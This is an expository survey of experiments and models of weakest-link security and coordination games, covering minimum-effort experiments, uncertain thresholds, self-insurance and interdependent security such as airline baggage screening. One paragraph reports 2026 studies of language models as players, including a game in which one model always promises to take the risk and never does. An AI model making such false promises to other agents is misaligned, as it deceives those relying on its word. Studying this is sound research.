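Payoff dominance did badly in the best-known experiment on this game. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put undergraduates at Texas A&M University into groups of 14 to 16 and had each choose an effort from 1 to 7. Effort takes the place of protection here, since everyone benefits from the group's lowest effort and pays for their own. In dollars, a player's payoff in each round was

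0.60 + 0.20 · min(e₁, ..., eₙ) − 0.10 · eᵢ.

In the earlier notation, a is 0.20 and b is 0.10, so effort costs half of what it can earn. The constant 0.60 only keeps payoffs above zero.

| Own effort | Group's lowest is 7 | Group's lowest is 4 | Group's lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Every outcome in which all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium, and everyone prefers the one where they all choose 7. But a player who expects each of 14 others to choose independently between 7 and 1 should choose 7 only if each of them is at least 95% likely to choose 7.

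The players knew the payoffs but couldn't talk to one another. After each round they learned the group's lowest effort and, with minor exceptions, nothing else about the others' choices. The stakes were reasonable for students, who could earn from $5.74 to $35.30 in a typical two-hour session (Crawford 1991, *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*).

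First-round choices varied widely. By the tenth round, 72% of players were choosing an effort of 1, and it was the most common choice in every group. In a group that stays at 1, each player earns 0.70 per round instead of the possible 1.30.

Some of the groups then played a version in which effort was free. In the first round 84% of players chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. When effort had a cost again, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds. So the players probably understood the game well enough, and several rounds of nearly unanimous high effort did not keep effort high after the cost returned.

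The collapse wasn't free riding, since a player who chooses 1 earns 0.70 whatever the others do.

### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck and colleagues also had students play in pairs with the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90% of players reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When everyone got a new partner each round, efforts drifted with no clear trend.

The theories of small errors predict that high effort will prevail only if a exceeds n·b. In the large groups, n·b was between 1.40 and 1.60, seven or eight times a, and effort collapsed. When effort was free, n·b was zero, and effort rose to the highest level. Both results fit the prediction, but a and n·b were so far apart that a much cruder theory would have fit too.

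For pairs, n·b is 0.20, which equals a. The potential is then the same at every shared effort, so the theory does not predict one over another. This is roughly consistent with the aimless drift among changing partners, but it does not explain why the fixed pairs succeeded. The most likely explanation is that a player with a permanent partner can choose 7 now in the hope that the partner will choose 7 later. Crawford thinks that players tried to influence later choices only in the fixed pairs, and elsewhere used past rounds mainly to predict what others would do.

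Some direct evidence suggests that people are willing to give up earnings for this kind of influence. In *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) asked players in a repeated game what they expected the lowest effort among the others to be. Many chose a higher effort than that, which would make no sense in a single round because the extra effort would only reduce their earnings.

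A few pessimists can also do less harm when players get a new random partner each round. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that, with these payoffs, a player with a random partner does best to match the median effort in the population, while a player in a large group does best to match the minimum. Suppose that three of fifteen people choose 1 and the rest choose 7. In the large group, the best reply is 1. With random partners, a player who chooses 7 has only about a one in five chance of meeting someone who chose 1, and so should stay at 7.

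The minimum is also low at the start because there are many players. If everyone picked an effort from 1 to 7 at random, the lowest would average 2.9 in a pair and 1.1 in a group of fifteen. Players then move towards the minimum they have just seen, and as long as their choices vary a little, someone may go even lower. Crawford estimates that players' doubts about one another start high and fade towards zero as they learn to predict each other. Until the doubts fade, they reduce effort, and the group then stays at the level it has reached.

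### What happens when effort gets cheaper

The Texas experiment tested only two costs, zero and half the benefit. To test the effect of cost further, Goeree and Holt ran six sessions with ten University of Virginia students each. Every round, each student was paired with a random partner and chose any effort from 110 to 170. Students earned the lower of the two efforts in cents, minus 0.25 or 0.75 cents per unit of their own effort, depending on the session. Since a is 1, n·b was 0.5 in the low-cost sessions and 1.5 in the high-cost ones.

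The set of equilibria is the same at both costs, and everyone prefers the one at 170. Average effort also started near the midpoint, 140, at both costs, but the averages had separated by the fifth round. Over the last three rounds, effort averaged 159 in the low-cost sessions and 126 in the high-cost sessions, and every choice in the low-cost sessions was above the midpoint.

The students kept changing partners, so their choices within a session weren't independent. The fair comparison is therefore between the three low-cost sessions and the three high-cost sessions. Choices ended higher in every low-cost session than in any high-cost session, which would happen one time in twenty if cost made no difference. This is modest evidence on its own, but the effect is large and in the direction predicted by the theory.

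If errors were vanishingly small, the groups should have gone all the way to 170 or 110, but they didn't. Playing longer doesn't seem to close the gap, because in two further sessions of twenty rounds, average effort stopped moving towards the extremes after round six or seven. Goeree and Holt get much closer with the model in which costly errors are rarer. They chose the amount of noise that best fits the data, and the model gives averages of 154 and 126.

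A better test is to use the same amount of noise to predict a new game. For groups of three, the model predicted 154 at a cost of 0.1 and 129 at a cost of 0.5. The higher-cost session ended close to its prediction, but in the lower-cost session everyone reached 170 after round seven and stayed there. The model also doesn't account for why one of the higher-cost two-player sessions ended at 112 while the other two ended at 131 and 135. Players in the session that ended at 112 made unusually low choices in the first few rounds, and these seem to have led to the low choices later.

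| Experiment | Players | n·b divided by a | What happened to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, effort free | 14–16 | 0 | 96% at the top by round 5 |
| Virginia | 3 | 0.3 | Rose to the top |
| Virginia | 2 | 0.5 | Rose to 159 (of 110–170) |
| Texas, new partners | 2 | 1 | No clear trend |
| Texas, fixed partners | 2 | 1 | 90% at the top within 7 rounds |
| Virginia | 2 | 1.5 | Fell to 126 |
| Virginia | 3 | 1.5 | Fell to around 130 |
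| Texas, large groups | 14–16 | 7–8 | 72% at the bottom within 10 rounds |

Effort rose wherever the ratio was below 1 and fell wherever it was above 1. Payoff dominance predicts the highest effort in every row. The table can't distinguish small errors from risk dominance, because none of these experiments used a cost at which the two theories' predictions differ. For three players, that cost would have been between about 0.33 and 0.38 of the benefit.

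In *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015) chose payoffs with low benefits from coordination relative to the cost of failing to coordinate. Groups without a leader ended up in the worst equilibrium.

### Is it group size that does the damage?

In 1994, Marc Knez and Colin Camerer compared groups of different sizes, with the cost set at half the benefit. Goeree and Holt report that coordination got steadily worse as groups grew, with the largest drop between two players and three. Knez and Camerer's explanation was that in a pair, each player has to worry only about what the other believes about them, while with a third player, everyone also has to think about what the other two believe about each other.

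Comparing a with n·b suggests a simpler explanation. At that cost, two players are exactly on the boundary and three are beyond it. If this explanation is right, a third player should do little harm when the cost of effort is low, whereas harder reasoning about beliefs should cause problems whatever that cost. The Virginia group of three at a cost of 0.1 reached the highest effort level, which favours the simpler explanation, but this was only one session of twelve people.

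Under this rule of thumb, if a group of defenders doubles in size, the price of protection must halve for the group's prospects to stay the same.

Effort in a large group need not collapse if something other than the minimum sets the payoff. In a 1991 experiment by the Texas team, groups of nine earned more when their median effort was higher, and the median stayed at its first-round value in all twelve sessions. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) object in *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, that the penalties changed too, so the minimum rule may not be what causes the collapse. In the median game, the penalty for missing the median grew with the square of the distance, and a large miss could lead to a loss. That may have kept players close together.

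Goeree and Holt removed this difference by running a three-player median game with an ordinary cost per unit of effort. Final efforts averaged 157 at a cost of 0.1, about 137 at 0.4 and 113 at 0.6. So effort can fall under the median rule too if it costs enough.

### How common is failure?

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that groups probably fail to coordinate only in unusual cases, both in experiments and in everyday life. Their conclusion is surprising given the Texas results, and their own survey supports only part of it.

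The collapse of effort replicates well. The survey lists several teams that saw it with the Texas payoffs in groups of 6 to 14, and others that saw it with slightly different payoffs. Effort held up when experimenters lowered its cost, made groups smaller, kept partners permanent or let players communicate, among other changes. The survey is optimistic because many such changes worked. But how often failure occurs outside the laboratory depends on how often real groups have these advantages, which a list of what works in experiments doesn't show.

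The survey also doesn't estimate how much effect each change has. Devetag and Ortmann judged a statistical meta-analysis impossible then, partly because few researchers had changed just one thing at a time.

Security defenders mostly choose among losses, whereas the Texas players always earned something. Some experiments suggest that people behave differently when the same outcomes are presented as losses, though this is disputed. Devetag and Ortmann knew of no study that had systematically varied negative payoffs in these games.

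### The Copenhagen exception

Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, ran a standard version of the game in Copenhagen and got a very different result. Even groups of six frequently reached the best equilibrium. Effort should have fallen in these groups, because it cost half the benefit, which made n·b three times a.

Engelmann and Normann attribute this to the participants. They compared their results with experiments of the same design in other countries, where groups had done much worse. In their own data, groups with more Danes had higher minimum effort. If they are right, some of the failures elsewhere reflect who was playing as well as the rules of the game. However, the link between the number of Danes and effort is only a correlation, and the other students in Copenhagen may have differed from the Danes in more than nationality.

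A larger experiment in the same city casts some doubt on the exception. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, put 312 people into 78 groups of four. Only seven groups reached the best equilibrium. Danes again chose higher efforts in the first round, but groups with more Danes didn't end up coordinating better.

Gärtner and colleagues deliberately made their game harder by setting the cost of effort at two thirds of the benefit, but their groups were smaller. To make high effort worthwhile, a player in their game needs each of three others to be about 87% likely to match it. The figure is also about 87% in the earlier experiment, where a player had five others to rely on and effort cost half the benefit. The two games are equally demanding by that measure, so the higher cost doesn't obviously explain the difference in results. Some players in the earlier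 experiment saw everyone's choices rather than just the minimum, which may have helped.

In the first round of the new experiment, players chose an average effort of about 5 out of 7, but the lowest choice in each group averaged only 2.5 to 2.8. Under the weakest-link rule, a high average does little for a group if its lowest choice is low.

The Danes in this experiment were also more trusting, altruistic and patient than the other players, and less inclined to take revenge. Gärtner and colleagues suggest that such traits may partly explain the 2010 result. But in their own data, the only statistically significant predictor of a group's final minimum was its average score on a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people check an answer that seems obvious.

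Their main purpose was to re-examine another exception, a 1998 experiment in which Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart had groups of eight play for 10, 30 or 90 rounds. One in six groups reached the best equilibrium in the 10-round games, three in six in the 30-round games and five in six in the 90-round games. If the extra rounds caused the improvement, defenders who deal with one another for years might also coordinate better. But the longer games also paid less per round, so the improvement may have come from players being more willing to experiment.

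Gärtner and colleagues separately varied the number of rounds, either 10 or 50, and the stakes, by a factor of five. Neither made any difference. Three of 38 groups reached the top in the 10-round games, and four of 40 did in the 50-round games. The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an effect like the one from 1998.

Players responded differently after a bad round. In the 90-round games of 1998, players who had chosen their group's lowest effort raised it 62% of the time. In the 50-round games in Copenhagen, they did so only 8% to 19% of the time, and mostly the other players lowered their effort instead. The software may partly explain the difference, because a player who ran out of time in the 1998 games automatically kept the previous round's effort, which would have slowed any retreat from high effort. In any case, playing many rounds together doesn't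 reliably get a group out of low effort.

### A game with attacks and self-insurance

In a 2008 pilot study at the University of California, Berkeley, described in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang let players buy self-insurance, the equivalent of a backup, which the experiments above did not offer. Each player had one slider for protection and another for self-insurance. The game ran without a break for 150 rounds of five seconds each, and an attack occurred in about a third of them.

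The players learned what the two sliders were for, but not that the least protected player determined everyone's security. They didn't know how many others were in their group, what the others were doing or how the payoffs worked. After each round, they learned only what had happened to them.

Grossklags and colleagues set the same cost for protection and self-insurance. They predicted that either everyone would protect or everyone would insure, with equal payoffs either way. But the cut-off from their earlier work implies that, at equal costs, shared protection is an equilibrium only if it is complete. Self-insurance works whatever the others do, so a player with any doubt about them should insure.

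The study reports on three groups:

- In one pair, a player kept moving both sliders, usually together, and rarely left them alone for five rounds. The other tended to change one slider at a time. They never settled down.
- In another pair, both players arrived at high protection. Few attacks succeeded after round 50, yet both went on paying for a good deal of self-insurance.
- In the group of three, two players ended up close to insuring without protecting. The third never adapted to them, even though at least one of the others had low protection from round 30 onwards.

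No group converged to a predicted equilibrium in 150 rounds. Grossklags and colleagues found this surprising, since players in earlier weakest-link experiments usually settled on some equilibrium within a few rounds. But those players knew the payoffs and saw the minimum every round. The Berkeley players had to work out the rules from only about 50 attacks, and they couldn't tell from a successful attack whose protection had failed. The pilot therefore tested whether people can find an equilibrium by trial and error, a situation arguably closer to that of an ordinary computer user.

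Three groups, with seven people in all, are too few to show much. Even if half of all such groups would converge, three in a row would fail to do so one time in eight. Only a convergence rate above about 63% would be hard to reconcile with the result. The pilot also differed from the classic experiments in several ways at once (random attacks, self-insurance, hidden rules and very short rounds), so its results don't show which difference kept the players from settling. The most useful observation may be that two players paid for both kinds of security when one would have done. In theory, players who know the game would not do this, but it seems natural for a worried person who doesn't know it.

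### Language models as players

Two studies from 2026 used language models as players. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in a ten-player game with efforts from 0 to 10 and a payoff of twice the minimum minus one's own effort. Play was close to the best outcome 64% of the time, although n·b is five times a. The paper's scale runs from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for a Nash equilibrium, which is misleading here because everyone choosing 10 is also a Nash equilibrium: a player who drops to 9 saves 1 and loses 2. The models were therefore finding the best equilibrium rather than sacrificing their own interests. All ten players in each simulation were the same model, so their choices were probably far from independent, which makes high effort much less risky. In *Byzantine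 Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four models exchange one-word messages and then choose between a safe payoff of 3 and a risky option that pays 10 if all four choose it and 0 otherwise. All four took the risk in 77% of rounds. This necessarily fell to 0% when one player always promised to take the risk and never did. The other three still took the risk 98% of the time in the first round and 38% in the fifth and last, although the safe option would have paid them more every time.

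## What if defenders do not know how strong the attack will be?

In the Texas experiment, each step up in the group's lowest effort earned everyone a little more. But where protection must reach a threshold, as with the two-metre surge on Anarchia, only the step that reaches it brings any benefit.

Coordination is simpler when defenders know the threshold. Suppose an attack fails if the lowest protection is at least Q and succeeds otherwise. Any level between zero and Q costs money and stops nothing, so if bQ is less than pL, the only equilibria that remain are everyone protecting at Q and nobody protecting. If Q could lie anywhere in a range, a slightly higher minimum stops slightly more of the possible attacks, and every shared level in the range can be an equilibrium again. The defenders then have to coordinate on how much to protect as well as whether to do so.

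### Ten players and a threshold

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, tested the difference on 580 students in Vienna, in groups of ten. Each player had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The first ten tokens cost the contributor €0.10 each and the next ten €0.50 each. Every contributed token paid €0.05 to each of the ten members, whether or not the group reached its threshold. If the group fell short, every member lost €15, an amount equal to their show-up fee.

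In the weakest-link groups, every member had to contribute at least the threshold. Some groups knew that it was 15 tokens. Some knew only that it was equally likely to be 14, 15 or 16, and others only that it was equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 20. The table shows what each player can expect if all ten contribute the same amount, compared with keeping every token and escaping the loss.

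| Everyone contributes | Threshold known to be 15 | Threshold from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −€15.00 | −€15.00 |
| 10 | −€11.00 | −€9.64 |
| 15 | +€4.00 | −€2.82 |
| 20 | +€4.00 | +€4.00 |

Each token beyond the tenth costs the giver €0.50 and pays the group €0.50 in total, so the extra safety costs the group nothing. With a threshold from 10 to 20, the ten players would therefore be best off if each gave 20.

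No player would gain by being the only one to leave that outcome, either. A player who gives nothing while the others give 20 saves €5 and loses €15. Carlsson and colleagues find that every shared contribution from 10 to 20 is an equilibrium, as is zero. For example, if everyone gives 15, a player who drops to 14 saves €0.45 but raises the chance of the €15 loss by one in eleven, which costs €1.36 on average. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for everyone to give 20.

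### A few low contributions

Before choosing, players could send their group a non-binding pledge of their own contribution and a proposal for the group's total. Carlsson and colleagues calculated each group's chance of success from its lowest contribution, so that a lucky draw of the threshold wouldn't distort the comparison.

When the threshold was known, nine of the ten weakest-link groups met it. The average chance of success fell to 46% when the threshold ranged from 14 to 16, and to 15% when it ranged from 10 to 20. Both drops were statistically significant, although each version had only eight to ten groups.

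Part of each drop would have occurred even if players had not changed their contributions. A group whose lowest contribution is 15 is certain to meet a threshold of 15, but it has only a 55% chance if the threshold could be anything from 10 to 20. The middle column below shows what would have happened if players had contributed as they did when they knew the threshold, assuming the lowest contribution in each of the nine successful groups was 15.

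| Threshold | Chance of success | Chance with the same contributions as under a known threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 15, known | 90% | 90% |
| 14 to 16 | 46% | 60% |
| 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

So with the widest range, about half of the fall came from the higher bar and half from people acting differently.

Average contributions were very similar across the three versions, and the most common contribution was 15 both with a known threshold and with the widest range. The change was in the lowest contributions. When the threshold was known, 99 of the 100 players gave at least 15, and the only group that failed did so because the remaining player gave 10. With the widest range, 17% of players gave less than 15, including 5% who gave nothing.

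Five in a hundred contributions were zero. If each player independently has a 5% chance of giving nothing, a group of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one such player. In fact, 40% of the groups were certain to fail because someone gave less than 10, the lowest possible threshold. The other groups' chances of success must have averaged about 25% to make the overall average 15%, which implies a lowest contribution of around 12 in those groups.

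### Why the good equilibria did not help

A player who gives nothing in this game is probably not free riding, since they lose €15 along with everyone else. Giving nothing makes sense for a player who expects another member to give less than 10, because the group will then fail for certain and each token costs the giver more than the €0.05 it returns.

Not knowing the threshold makes that kind of pessimism more tempting. A player choosing between 15 tokens and none, with a known threshold of 15, should give 15 only if each of the nine others is at least 83% likely to do the same. If the threshold could be as high as 20, a player choosing between 20 and none needs each of the others to be at least 89% likely to give 20. Carlsson and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Removing all the risk requires more from everyone when the threshold is uncertain, and agreeing on a lower contribution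 leaves some of the risk in place. (Comparing the equilibria in pairs for two players, they find that the higher contribution always risk-dominates the lower one, so that test would not have predicted the failures.)

But the required confidence rises only from 83% to 89%, which seems too little to explain such a collapse. It may matter more that players no longer have an obvious number to aim for. When the threshold is known to be 15, everyone knows what to give and what to expect from the others. When it could be anywhere from 10 to 20, one player might aim for the midpoint and another for the maximum, and the lower contribution limits the whole group's protection. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of the higher stakes.

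### What the pledges did

Everyone first played a round without pledges. They got no feedback before moving to new groups for the round with pledges, so they had little chance to learn between rounds. In the first round, the average chance of success under the weakest-link rule was 30% with a known threshold and 2% with the widest range.

Pledges tripled the success rate when the threshold was known. Every player who had given less than 15 in the first round pledged more than that in the second, and 77% of all players gave exactly what they had pledged. With the widest range, the success rate rose from 2% to 15%, but this rise is less certain (p = 0.07). Only 35% of players made the most common pledge, which was 20, and about half of all players gave exactly what they had pledged.

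The lowest contribution in a group did not differ significantly from the lowest pledge, so broken promises don't seem to be the main reason for these failures. Much of the problem was already present in the pledges players saw before choosing. A player who trusts the pledges has no reason to give more than the lowest one, so honest pledges of 20, 15 and 12 can bring everyone down to 12. When the threshold was known, by contrast, nearly everyone pledged the same amount.

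### When contributions add up

Carlsson and colleagues ran the same game with summed contributions. A group of ten needed 150 tokens in total, or an unknown number from 140 to 160 or from 100 to 200. In this version, uncertainty did not measurably reduce the chance of success. After pledges, the average chance was 60% with the known threshold, 74% with the narrow range and 50% with the wide one. Without pledges, it was 30% with the known threshold and 37% with the wide range.

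This is almost the reverse of the equilibrium prediction. With a total threshold from 100 to 200, one more token raises the chance of success by only one in 101, which is worth about €0.15 to the giver. Even with the €0.05 return, this is far less than the €0.50 cost of a token beyond the tenth. The only symmetric equilibrium (one in which everyone gives the same amount) is for everyone to give nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, each player has far more influence on the outcome and there are equilibria with high contributions, yet groups playing under that rule did much worse.

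When contributions are summed, players who give more can make up for those who give less, an effect that equilibrium analysis misses. With the widest range, 32% of players gave less than 15 tokens, but 25% gave all 20 and made up much of the difference. A group that gives 150 tokens in total has a 50% chance of success, however unevenly its members contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, a group in which nine players give 16 and one gives 6 is certain to fail, even though its total is also 150.

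These results conflict with two earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, published in 2012 and 2014. Carlsson and colleagues modelled the summed game on these experiments. In the 2012 experiment, 80% of groups met a known threshold, but at most 10% did when the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 tokens. Average group totals fell from 151 tokens to 77, below the lowest possible threshold. In the 2014 experiment, no group met the threshold when the range was only 140 to 160.

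Players in those experiments pledged about as much as the players in Vienna but gave only about half of what they had pledged. They had also played five practice rounds in changing groups, so they may have learned that people break their pledges. Carlsson and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation, but doubt that such a small difference in design should matter so much. The explanation seems plausible, but neither team tested it by varying the number of practice rounds. If it is right, the benefit of pledges in the Vienna weakest-link groups may also be fragile, because those players had never seen anyone break one.

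Other experiments with summed contributions mostly agree with Barrett and Dannenberg's results. Dannenberg, Löschel, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, found that groups always met a threshold they knew and that uncertainty generally made contributions more erratic. Uncertainty was most harmful when players didn't know the odds of each threshold, while early, credible commitments helped. McBride (2003) describes an exception in earlier work by Ramzi Suleiman, David Budescu and Amnon Rapoport, where more uncertainty could raise contributions if the threshold was low on average and lowered them if it was high. The effect of uncertainty on summed contributions therefore seems to depend on details such as the average threshold. The Vienna experiment was the first to test the effect under the weakest-link rule, and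 is so far the only one.

### Not knowing which part is weakest

A single defender can face a similar problem. A firm's own systems may form a weakest-link game against an attacker who looks for the easiest way in, and the firm may not know which way that is. In 2009, Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore published a model of this situation called the iterated weakest link. The attacker strikes the weakest component, the defender learns from the attack which one it was and can repair it, and the attacker moves on to the next weakest.

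A simplified example shows when waiting for attacks can be cheaper. A firm has ten components, each costing 20 to protect. Two are weak enough to attack profitably, but the firm doesn't know which. Each year the attacker breaks into one weak component, if any remain, and the firm loses 50. A repaired component stays safe.

| Plan | Spending on protection | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
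| Protect all ten first | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Wait, and repair what the attacker hits | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Protect the two weak ones first (if known) | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the firm knew the two weak components, it would protect them at once. Since it doesn't, protecting first means paying for eight components that nobody would have attacked. Waiting is cheaper when

L < b × (number of sound components / number of weak ones).

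Here the right-hand side is 20 × 8/2, or 80. At a loss of 100 per attack, protecting everything first would be the better plan.

Most firms know something about their weak points. Suppose three old components each have a 60% chance of being weak, and the other seven share the remaining risk, so the expected number of weak components is still two. Protecting a component in advance is worthwhile if its chance of being weak is above b/(L + b), which is 29% here. The firm should therefore protect the three old components in advance and wait on the rest, at an expected total cost of 74.

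Böhme and Moore also stress the extra costs of upgrading defences after an attack. If each emergency repair cost 30 more than planned protection, waiting would cost 200, the same as protecting everything in advance. Waiting also requires that the firm can survive the first loss and recognise how the attacker got in. Repairing the server can't undo some losses, such as the theft of a trade secret.

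In this model, if the firm happens to protect one of the two weak components, the attacker uses the other, so the first year's loss is unchanged. The benefit comes in the second year, when no weak component is left. A manager who judged the spending by the first year's results would conclude that it had achieved nothing.

Böhme and Moore argue that low spending can be rational even if a firm's security doesn't depend on anyone else. When firms do depend on one another, waiting looks much worse for the group. If each breach also cost nine partners 50 each, the ten firms would lose a total of 500 per attack, and protecting all ten components up front would be far cheaper for them. But the firm that has to pay for protection would still wait, because its own loss of 50 is below the cut-off of 80.

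### Misjudging the chance of an attack

The defenders in these models may lack information, but they weigh the probabilities they have correctly. Experiments on risky choices suggest that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller. Hota and Sundaram (2015) analyze how this affects the weakest-link game in *Interdependent Security Games on Networks under Behavioral Probability Weighting*.

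One formula they use, from the economist Drazen Prelec, turns a true probability x into a perceived probability

w(x) = exp(−(−ln x)^α).

When α = 1, defenders perceive probabilities accurately, and lower values of α distort their perception more. At α = 0.6, a defender treats a 2% chance as 10%, a 50% chance as 45% and a 90% chance as 77%. Reducing a small risk to zero therefore feels like a bigger change than it is, as does making a certain disaster slightly less likely. Changes in the middle of the range feel smaller than they are.

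Suppose an attack is certain to come and succeeds with probability 1 minus the lowest protection. Defender i then acts as if its payoff were

−L · w(1 − min(e₁, ..., eₙ)) − b · eᵢ.

Raising protection above the minimum is still a waste, so all defenders choose the same level in equilibrium. Uncertainty about the attack's strength only changes which levels they can sustain. The figures below use Hota and Sundaram's conditions with L = 100 and α = 0.6.

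| Cost of full protection | Shared levels in equilibrium, accurate defenders | Shared levels in equilibrium, defenders who misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 70 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.36, and 0.98 to 1 |
| 90 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 120 | 0 only | 0 to 0.11 |

At a cost of 70, the middle levels of protection are no longer equilibria. If everyone protects at 0.6, a defender who cuts back to 0.36 saves 17. Its true expected loss rises by 24, but the increase feels like only 15, so it cuts back. If everyone protects fully, a defender would save 45 by dropping to 0.36, but giving up complete safety feels like an extra loss of 54, so it keeps full protection.

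Full protection stops being an equilibrium when the cost exceeds about 83, although it is still worth having at a cost of 90. Above 83, a defender at full protection expects a large cut in protection to save more than it loses, and the highest level the group can sustain drops from 1 to about 0.20.

Misjudging probabilities can also lead defenders to keep some protection that accurate defenders would abandon. At a cost of 120, each unit costs more than it saves, but the first small reduction in a near-certain loss feels valuable enough to pay for. Hota and Sundaram conclude from such cases that this kind of misjudgment rules out completely unprotected equilibria, which is true of their best-shot game but not of the weakest-link game. Their own result leaves zero protection as a weakest-link equilibrium at every cost, because a defender who overrates the benefit of a dike still gains nothing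 from building one alone.

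## Do the results hold under other models of attack and spread?

Under the weakest-link rule, an intruder who gets past the least protected defender harms everyone equally. Many attackers don't work this way. A criminal who wants to send spam from other people's computers needs many machines and doesn't care whose they are, so he can use whichever are easiest to break into.

### When the attacker hits only the least protected

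*Nash Equilibria for Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents*, by Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, studies a game in which the attacker always compromises the defender with the lowest protection, or all who tie for lowest, and everyone else escapes. Even full protection can't stop the attack, because the attacker may exploit flaws that nobody knew about, so protection affects only who suffers.

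This game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each defender chooses a definite level of protection. If everyone is at zero, any defender can escape attack by adding a small amount. If everyone shares a higher level, the attacker hits them all, so any one of them could drop to zero, suffer the same loss and save the cost of protection. If the levels differ, a defender above the lowest can save money by cutting back to a level still just above it.

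Defenders therefore have to be unpredictable. Suppose n identical defenders each pick a level at random from the same distribution. A defender at level e pays be for certain and loses pL if all the others are at e or higher. In equilibrium, every level it uses must have the same expected cost, which is the cost of going without protection and being sure of a hit. That cost is pL, or d if self-insurance is cheaper:

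b·e + pL · Pr(all others at e or higher) = min(pL, d).

With two defenders, pL = 10, b = 2 and no self-insurance, each chooses full protection 80% of the time and otherwise picks a lower level at random.

| Defenders | Cost of self-insurance | Chance that a defender protects fully | Average protection | Group's expected cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not available | 0.80 | 0.90 | 20 | 10 |
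| 10 | not available | 0.98 | 0.99 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 40 | 4 |

The group's total cost is lowest when one defender, whom Johnson and colleagues call a sacrificial lamb, goes without protection and either takes the loss or buys backups, while the others buy a token amount of protection. In equilibrium, ten defenders without self-insurance spend almost as much as they can on protection, and 78% of the time they all choose the highest level and the attacker hits all ten.

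That outcome depends on how the attacker treats ties. If the attacker attacked only one of the tied defenders, chosen at random, full protection by all ten would be a pure equilibrium with a total cost of 30. That cost is less extreme but still three times the lowest possible.

Larger groups protect more in this game, whereas they usually protect less under the weakest-link rule. In a larger group, someone else is more likely to have the least protection, so a defender would cut back unless the others were protecting heavily.

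Doubt about the others also has a different effect in this game. A defender who knew that its only neighbour's protection level was 0.5 would choose a level just above 0.5, but one who can't predict the neighbour's level often buys much more protection. A defender who expects a neighbour to be unprotected still spends little, but in this game that is because the neighbour draws the attack away rather than letting the attacker in.

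When defenders differ, there may be no equilibrium even if they can randomize their choices. Suppose that pL is 10 for both A and B, protection costs A 4 and B 2, and backups cost A 2 and B 4. A never chooses a protection level above 0.5, because backups would be cheaper. B can then guarantee its escape by choosing a level just above 0.5, which costs about 1. But if B always does that, A gives up on protection, B needs only a token amount, and A can then overtake B cheaply. Johnson and colleagues prove that this cycle has no equilibrium when protection can vary continuously.

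The minimum also describes burglary poorly. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) consider a thief who picks at random among the houses without a visible alarm. Suppose there are ten houses, a burglary costs the owner 1,000 and an alarm costs 150. If nobody has an alarm, each owner expects to lose 100 and doesn't buy one. Once four houses have alarms, the expected loss for each of the others is 167, so they buy alarms too. The ten owners end up spending 1,500 to prevent a loss of 1,000.

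Hidden protection doesn't divert thieves in this way. Kunreuther and Heal cite a 1998 study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt of LoJack, a concealed device for tracing stolen cars. In high-crime areas, the total benefit to society of an additional unit was up to 15 times its cost, but the buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit. People can therefore invest too much in visible alarms and too little in hidden devices.

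### When a breach may not spread

Kunreuther and Heal's main example is airline baggage. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bomb was in a bag that had started in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London. An airline that screens only the bags it checks in can't stop a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

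Two airlines each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. An airline that doesn't screen has probability p of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and probability q of passing on one that destroys the other's. Screening costs b and removes both risks, but doesn't cover bags that arrive from the other airline. The table shows the expected cost to the airline choosing the row.

| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't |
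|---|---|---|
| Screen | b | b + qL |
| Don't screen | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The factor 1 − p appears because a plane destroyed by one bomb can't be lost again to another. If the other airline screens, screening pays when b is below pL. If the other doesn't, it pays when

b + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to b < pL(1 − q).

In Kunreuther and Heal's example, p is 0.2, q is 0.1 and L is 1,000, so the two cut-offs are 200 and 180. If screening costs 185, the airlines are in equilibrium when both screen and also when neither does. Each airline's expected cost is 185 if both screen and 280 if neither does.

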